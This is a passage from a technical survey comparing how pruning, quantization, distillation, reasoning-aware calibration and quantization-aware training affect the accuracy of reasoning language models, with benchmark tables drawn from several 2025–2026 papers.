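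Even if the last layer is especially important, that does not explain why pruning does more harm than quantization. Zhang and colleagues calculated each matrix's share of the total importance before and after compression. With 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this share fell most in the last layer and in the gate projections of the middle layers. AlphaPruning at 30% sparsity affected similar places. The extra harm from pruning must therefore come from something else, such as how much it disturbs those matrices.

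However, this comparison covers only mild pruning. The researchers chose 30% sparsity because the model's output at 50% was too garbled to analyze. At 30%, the model was almost as accurate as the original, so the similar patterns do not show where heavier pruning damages the model.

Von Rad and colleagues tested location more directly by pruning only the attention matrices, only the feed-forward matrices, or only the first or second half of the layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Each version lost 9.62% of the model's weights and kept 93% to 97% of the knowledge score but only 10% to 21% of the reasoning score, wherever the pruning took place. These reasoning scores are hard to believe, because the same model kept 40% to 48% after losing half its weights. They are also below the 25 that guessing on GPQA-Diamond would produce by itself. A fault in the prompts or the grading would explain the low scores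 better than the pruning.

### Why these explanations do not extend to distillation

None of this explains why quantized models usually score higher than distilled ones. The error calculation assumes that the best compressed weights are those closest to the original ones. That is reasonable when nobody retrains the model, but distillation changes the weights on purpose. Training can improve a Minitron student by moving its weights far from the teacher's. The R1-Distill models' weights never came from R1, so there is no weight-by-weight error to calculate.

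The number of weights does not explain the results either. The two Minitron students have almost the same number of weights but very different GSM8K scores, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B scores far higher on competition mathematics than Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same number of weights.

To measure how distillation affected the Llama and Qwen students' knowledge, researchers would have to test the same models before DeepSeek fine-tuned them. Zhang and colleagues instead compared the students with R1 on MuSiQue and concluded that distillation harms knowledge. R1 scored 17.0% by exact match, compared with 13.3% for the 70-billion-weight Llama student and 2.7% for the 32-billion-weight Qwen student. But R1 is a different model with its own training data, so the students' lower scores may reflect facts that Llama and Qwen lacked before distillation.

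The importance scores also show which matrices became important when a Llama or Qwen model learned to reason, but not which of R1's abilities the distilled student failed to learn. A direct test would compare a quantized model with a distilled student of the same size in bytes, both made from the same original model, and vary how much training the student receives.

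## Training and calibration that restore lost accuracy

Most of the quantized and pruned models in the earlier comparisons were made with default settings and had no further training. Better calibration data can restore much of the reasoning accuracy lost to pruning, and brief training can restore most of that lost to 4-bit rounding. The best repaired pruned models come close to the accuracy of their originals, but they still take up slightly more memory than 8-bit models, which lose almost no accuracy even without repair.

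### Reasoning problems instead of web text

SparseGPT and Wanda usually use calibration data from C4, a large collection of web pages. A weight that matters mainly for algebra may multiply small inputs on such pages, so these methods may remove it. To test this, von Rad and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of training problems from GSM8K, MATH and ARC Challenge instead.

| Model | Calibration data | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HellaSwag |
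|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT, 50% | Default | 36.9 | 8.4 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT, 50% | Reasoning | 55.0 | 12.0 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit AWQ | Default | 73.3 | 22.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit AWQ | Reasoning | 77.9 | 21.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT, 50% | Default | 74.9 | 43.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT, 50% | Reasoning | 80.1 | 59.0 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit AWQ | Default | 86.6 | 72.2 | 79.6 |
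| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit AWQ | Reasoning | 84.5 | 73.8 | 54.7 |

The pruned Llama model gained 18 points on GSM8K, and the pruned Qwen model gained 16 on MATH-500. Von Rad and colleagues slightly overstate the contrast when they report no significant improvement for quantized models, because the Llama model quantized with AWQ gained 4.6 points on GSM8K, more than the 95% margin of 3.3. But the quantized Qwen model lost 2 points on that test, and neither quantized model changed much on MATH-500.

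Quantization remained more accurate than pruning when both methods used reasoning data for calibration, but the gap narrowed. AWQ's lead over SparseGPT on GSM8K shrank from 36 to 23 points for Llama and from 12 to 4 for Qwen. Some of the pruned models' improvement may be specific to GSM8K and MATH, since the calibration set contained problems from both.

The 25-point drop on HellaSwag for the quantized Qwen model is hard to explain. Lin and colleagues found that changing the calibration text hardly affected AWQ, even at 3 bits, so this run may have been faulty. The experiment also left out GPTQ, which depends more on its calibration data than AWQ does.

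### Pruning a reasoning model with its own chains of thought

A reasoning model reads a short problem and then writes thousands of tokens, so most of its activations come from its own text. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) used that text for calibration in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*. They had the unpruned model solve mathematics problems, then calibrated SparseGPT on the problems together with up to 8,192 tokens of each chain of thought, a method they call reasoning-aware compression (RAC). The table compares MATH-500 scores at 50% sparsity for RAC, calibration on web text, and calibration on the problems alone, using a million tokens for each.

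| Model | Unpruned | Web text | Problems only | Problems and chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.2 | 35.6 | 49.6 | 66.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.6 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 90.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 94.1 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 86.6 | 50.8 | 65.4 | 71.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.4 | 81.8 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2 | 56.4 | 47.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.2 | 83.0 | 93.2 | 96.2 |

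The loss for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 19 points to under 4. The score of 47.0 for Qwen3-8B is probably a copying error, because Qwen3-1.7B has the same score and run time. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, Qwen3-14B scored 66.7% unpruned, 30.0% when pruned using web text, and 60.0% when pruned using its own reasoning chains.

A better pruning algorithm recovers more accuracy. ALPS solves the same problem as SparseGPT but optimizes iteratively instead of making one pass through the columns. With RAC data, it raised the pruned Qwen3-8B from 86.2% to 94.0% on MATH-500, and the pruned Qwen3-14B matched the unpruned model's 66.7% on AIME 2025.

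Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *Think Before You Prune* that chains make better calibration data when they come from hard problems rather than easy ones, and when they are of medium length rather than very short or very long. Their selection method therefore drops problems that the model solves more than 75% of the time. For each remaining problem, it normally takes the correct solution of median length. The next table gives their results with SparseGPT at 50% sparsity. The AIME column covers 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, with four attempts at each.

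| Model | Calibration data | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Unpruned | 93.0 | 92.3 | 43.8 | 40.8 |
| | Web text | 89.4 | 78.3 | 21.7 | 26.6 |
| | Published solutions | 90.8 | 86.7 | 31.3 | 24.4 |
| | Own chains | 91.6 | 89.0 | 34.3 | 34.8 |
| | Own chains, selected | 91.1 | 89.9 | 39.2 | 38.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Unpruned | 91.6 | 90.3 | 45.4 | 42.4 |
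| | Web text | 76.4 | 56.0 | 5.8 | 14.1 |
| | Published solutions | 80.4 | 70.6 | 19.6 | 9.5 |
| | Own chains | 84.2 | 76.0 | 22.5 | 17.3 |
| | Own chains, selected | 84.8 | 77.1 | 26.3 | 18.2 |

The Qwen model recovered most of its losses, while the Llama model still lost 19 points on AIME. Even Llama's best score on GPQA-Diamond is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to name an option. In UniComp, pruning also harmed Llama more than it harmed Qwen.

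When Xiang and colleagues removed the chain of thought from each response and kept only the final write-up, the Qwen model's average over five tests fell from 60.1% to 55.7%, about the same as with the published solutions. Chains of thought from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, also worked less well than the model's own and lowered the GPQA-Diamond score by 10 points.

### Do correct solutions make better calibration data?

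Incorrect solutions were almost as useful as correct ones in the tests by Xiang and colleagues. On three hard tests, pruned models averaged 40.6% with incorrect solutions and 41.3% with correct ones. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *OBC-Prune*, nevertheless built a method around the difference. They collected 128 problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. To measure how much a sentence matters, they prevented later tokens from drawing on it and recorded how far the next-token probabilities moved. Each token then gets a weight in the calibration data:

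$$w_{\text{correct}} = 1 + 2e, \qquad w_{\text{wrong}} = 1 - 0.5e,$$

where *e* is the sentence's share of the total importance in its solution.

When pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 71.6% on MATH-500 using this method, 65.6% using the selection by Xiang and colleagues, 43.0% using RAC and 30.0% using web text. The unpruned model scored 88.6%.

The choice of problems and solutions is a more plausible cause of that gain than the weighting, which is unlikely to explain much of it. The shares in one solution add up to 1, so in a solution with 100 sentences the average share is 0.01, which gives weights of 1.02 and 0.995. Unless a few sentences have most of the share, nearly every token gets about the same weight. Accuracy also barely changed when the researchers varied the constants in the formulas.

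Results differ as much between laboratories as between these methods. For Qwen3-1.7B at 50% sparsity, Lucas and colleagues report 64.8% on MATH-500 with RAC. Nguyen and colleagues got 37.0% when they applied RAC to the same model, and 54.8% with their own method. Both teams found large gains over calibration on web text, but neither set of results is enough to determine which refinement is best.

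### What repaired pruning offers for the same memory

At 50% sparsity, a pruned model takes up slightly more memory than an 8-bit one. Since 8-bit models lose almost no accuracy, a pruned model can at best match them, even after training or calibration restores its accuracy.

Better calibration also can't shrink a pruned model to the size of a 4-bit model without a large loss of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues raised the sparsity of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in steps of 10 percentage points. With their calibration data, the model still solved about 46% of MATH-500 at 70% sparsity, or 5.8 bits per weight. At 80% sparsity, or 4.2 bits, it solved less than 5% with every kind of calibration data. The same model loses hardly any accuracy with 4-bit GPTQ or AWQ.

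Calibration clearly affects running time. Pruned models, like 3-bit models, write longer chains of thought. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 2,939 tokens per MATH-500 problem before pruning. At 50% sparsity, the average rose to 7,803 when the pruning was calibrated on web text, but only to 3,735 with their method. For the 1.5-billion-weight version, the share of responses that ran close to the length limit rose from 0.8% before pruning to 52% with web text and 16% with their method. In tests by Lucas and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B completed MATH-500 in 23 minutes before pruning, 135 minutes after pruning with web text and 35 minutes after pruning with its own chains of thought.

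The 2:4 pattern can speed up inference in practice. When Lucas and colleagues applied it to the feed-forward layers of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using RAC data, throughput rose from 1,426 to 1,740 tokens per second and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 94.1% to 89.6%. Adding 8-bit floating-point quantization raised throughput to 1,823 tokens per second and left accuracy almost unchanged at 89.2%.

### Simulated rounding and the straight-through gradient

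Quantized models need a different method, quantization-aware training, which changes the weights so that they still work after rounding. Good calibration data has little lost accuracy to restore at 4 bits and cannot restore enough at 2 bits.

Ordinary training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction each weight should move to reduce the loss, and then takes a small step in that direction. Rounding blocks this process because, as a weight changes, its rounded value stays constant and then jumps to the next grid point. The slope of the rounded value is therefore zero almost everywhere, so training would never move any weight.

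The solution is to keep an unrounded copy of every weight *w* during training. At each step, the software rounds the copy to get *ŵ*, runs the model with the rounded weights and calculates the gradient for those. It then applies this gradient to the unrounded copy, as if rounding had a slope of 1. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, write this rule, the straight-through estimator, as

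$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{w}} \cdot \mathbf{1}\left(Q_{\min} \le \frac{w}{s} \le Q_{\max}\right).$$

*L* is the loss and *s* is the scale. The last factor is 1 when the weight lies within the grid and 0 when it lies outside.

The weight 0.31 from the rounding example lies 4.52 steps from zero on the 4-bit grid, so it rounds up to 0.343. Suppose a smaller weight would reduce the loss, and each training step lowers the copy by 0.001. After one training step, the copy is 0.309 and the rounded weight has not changed. After two, the copy is 0.308, or 4.49 grid steps, so the rounded weight drops to 0.274. Small changes add up in the copy until they change the rounded weight, which is the one the model uses. When training ends, the developers keep only the rounded weights.

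### The full-precision model as teacher

Quantization-aware training can use the ordinary next-token loss. Quantization-aware distillation instead uses the full-precision model as the teacher of its low-bit copy, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities as the loss. This combines quantization with distillation, but the student keeps all the teacher's weights, in rounded form.

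Lv and colleagues compared the two losses at 3 bits, training on solutions to mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1 had written.

| Model | Weights | AIME 2022–25 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 16-bit | 21.7 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| | 3-bit, round-to-nearest | 0.8 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| | 3-bit, next-token training | 10.0 | 73.6 | 75.5 |
| | 3-bit, distillation | 14.4 | 76.2 | 75.9 |
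| Qwen3-4B | 16-bit | 58.9 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| | 3-bit, round-to-nearest | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| | 3-bit, next-token training | 14.4 | 81.8 | 88.3 |
| | 3-bit, distillation | 37.5 | 92.0 | 91.4 |

Using round-to-nearest as the baseline overstates how much accuracy training recovers. With 3-bit GPTQ and no training, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 10.0% on AIME and 71.6% on MATH-500, only 4 to 5 points below its scores with distillation. Training matters more when GPTQ fails. For Qwen3-0.6B at 3 bits, the full procedure, which starts from GPTQ's weights, scored 44.5 points higher on MATH-500 than GPTQ alone.

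Distillation had its largest advantage with Qwen3-4B, which Alibaba trained partly by reinforcement learning. Next-token training teaches such a model to imitate another model's solutions, which may overwrite what it learned from rewards. Distillation only trains the quantized copy to behave like the full-precision original.

Lv and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to the 3-bit R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It raised the round-to-nearest version's average accuracy only from 10.4% to 10.8%, because a model gets no reward if it never finds a right answer. Applied after distillation, it raised the average from 55.5% to 56.8%. The choice of training text also mattered. When they calibrated GPTQ on mathematics and then distilled on Wikipedia articles, accuracy dropped sharply and never returned to its starting level.

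Post-training methods fail at 2 bits. In *QUASAR* (2026), a model averaged 46.1% on five mathematics tests at full precision. With GPTQ, it averaged 44.1% at 4 bits, 36.5% at 3 bits and 0.6% at 2 bits. The paper's training method produced the only 2-bit version to beat 24.2%, the model's average before fine-tuning.

### Four-bit weights and activations after distillation

*Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) applies the method to reasoning models with both weights and activations in the 4-bit NVFP4 format. The table gives scores on AIME 2025, averaged over 48 attempts per problem.

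| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit, no training | 4-bit, next-token training | 4-bit, distillation | Tokens for distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super V1, 49B | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 0.3 billion |
| Nemotron Nano V2, 9B | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 | 6 billion |
| AceReason Nemotron 1.1, 7B | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 | 0.8 billion |

Distillation brought all three models to within 1.5 points of full precision. Recovery was less complete on GPQA-Diamond, where the 49-billion-weight model scored 66.5% at 16 bits, 62.1% when quantized without training, and 64.5% after distillation. These results slightly overstate the recovery because the researchers tested ten saved versions of each model and reported the one with the best average on the same benchmarks.

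Next-token training left AceReason, which Nvidia had trained by reinforcement learning, 12.6 points worse than no further training. The reason may be that next-token training produces a different model, as it did with the 49-billion-weight model. After next-token training, the 4-bit version of that model predicted the training text as well as the original, with a loss of 0.408 for both, but its probabilities had a divergence of 0.311 from the original's. After distillation, the divergence was only 0.004.

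The training text does not have to cover the subject being tested. AceReason scored 62.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam, after distillation on programming data alone, the same as with programming and mathematics data together. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) lists this ability to work with partial data as one practical advantage of distillation. Another is that developers do not have to repeat the original model's training stages.

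This repair takes far less compute than distilling a pruned model. By the estimate used for Minitron, training on AceReason's 0.8 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/200 of what a Minitron student needs. A 4-bit copy also starts much closer to its teacher than a model that has lost almost half its weights. Even after far more of this kind of training, the Minitron students kept at most two-thirds of the original's GSM8K score when von Rad and colleagues tested them.

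### Damaged copies as a training signal

Compression damage can also help improve a full-precision model. In *Weaken to Strengthen* (October 2026), Wu, Han and Cai quantized or pruned a copy of a reasoning model, then trained the original to move its predictions further from those of the damaged copy. For example, if only two tokens are possible and one has a probability of 60% in the original and 40% in the copy, their formula raises that token's target to 69%. Averaged over five models and five tests, accuracy rose by 4.0 points when the copy had 3-bit weights and by 5.5 points when it was pruned.

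The pruned copy was probably less damaged than the 3-bit copy, even though its gain was larger. Wu and colleagues removed weights smaller than a sixth of the largest in each group of 128. For normally distributed weights, this removes about 36% of them and causes a mean squared error of about 0.025, compared with about 0.07 for the 3-bit rounding.

### Models released in 4-bit form

Some developers now release their models with 4-bit weights instead of leaving compression to users. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses MXFP4, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking uses 4-bit integers. If a developer publishes neither 16-bit weights nor 16-bit scores, nobody outside the company can measure how much the rounding reduced accuracy.

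Nvidia used quantization-aware distillation to train an NVFP4 version of Nemotron 3 Nano, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. This version scored 87.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 89.1% for the 16-bit version, and 72.7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 73.0%. The loss was largest on LiveCodeBench, where the score fell from 72.1% to 68.9%.

Xin and colleagues kept parts of these models above 4 bits. Nemotron 3 Nano has only six attention layers, along with Mamba layers, which summarize earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. They kept the attention layers and the Mamba layers just before them at 16 bits, and stored the key-value cache at 8 bits. In Nemotron Nano V2, they kept the four attention layers, the first two layers and the last two at 16 bits.
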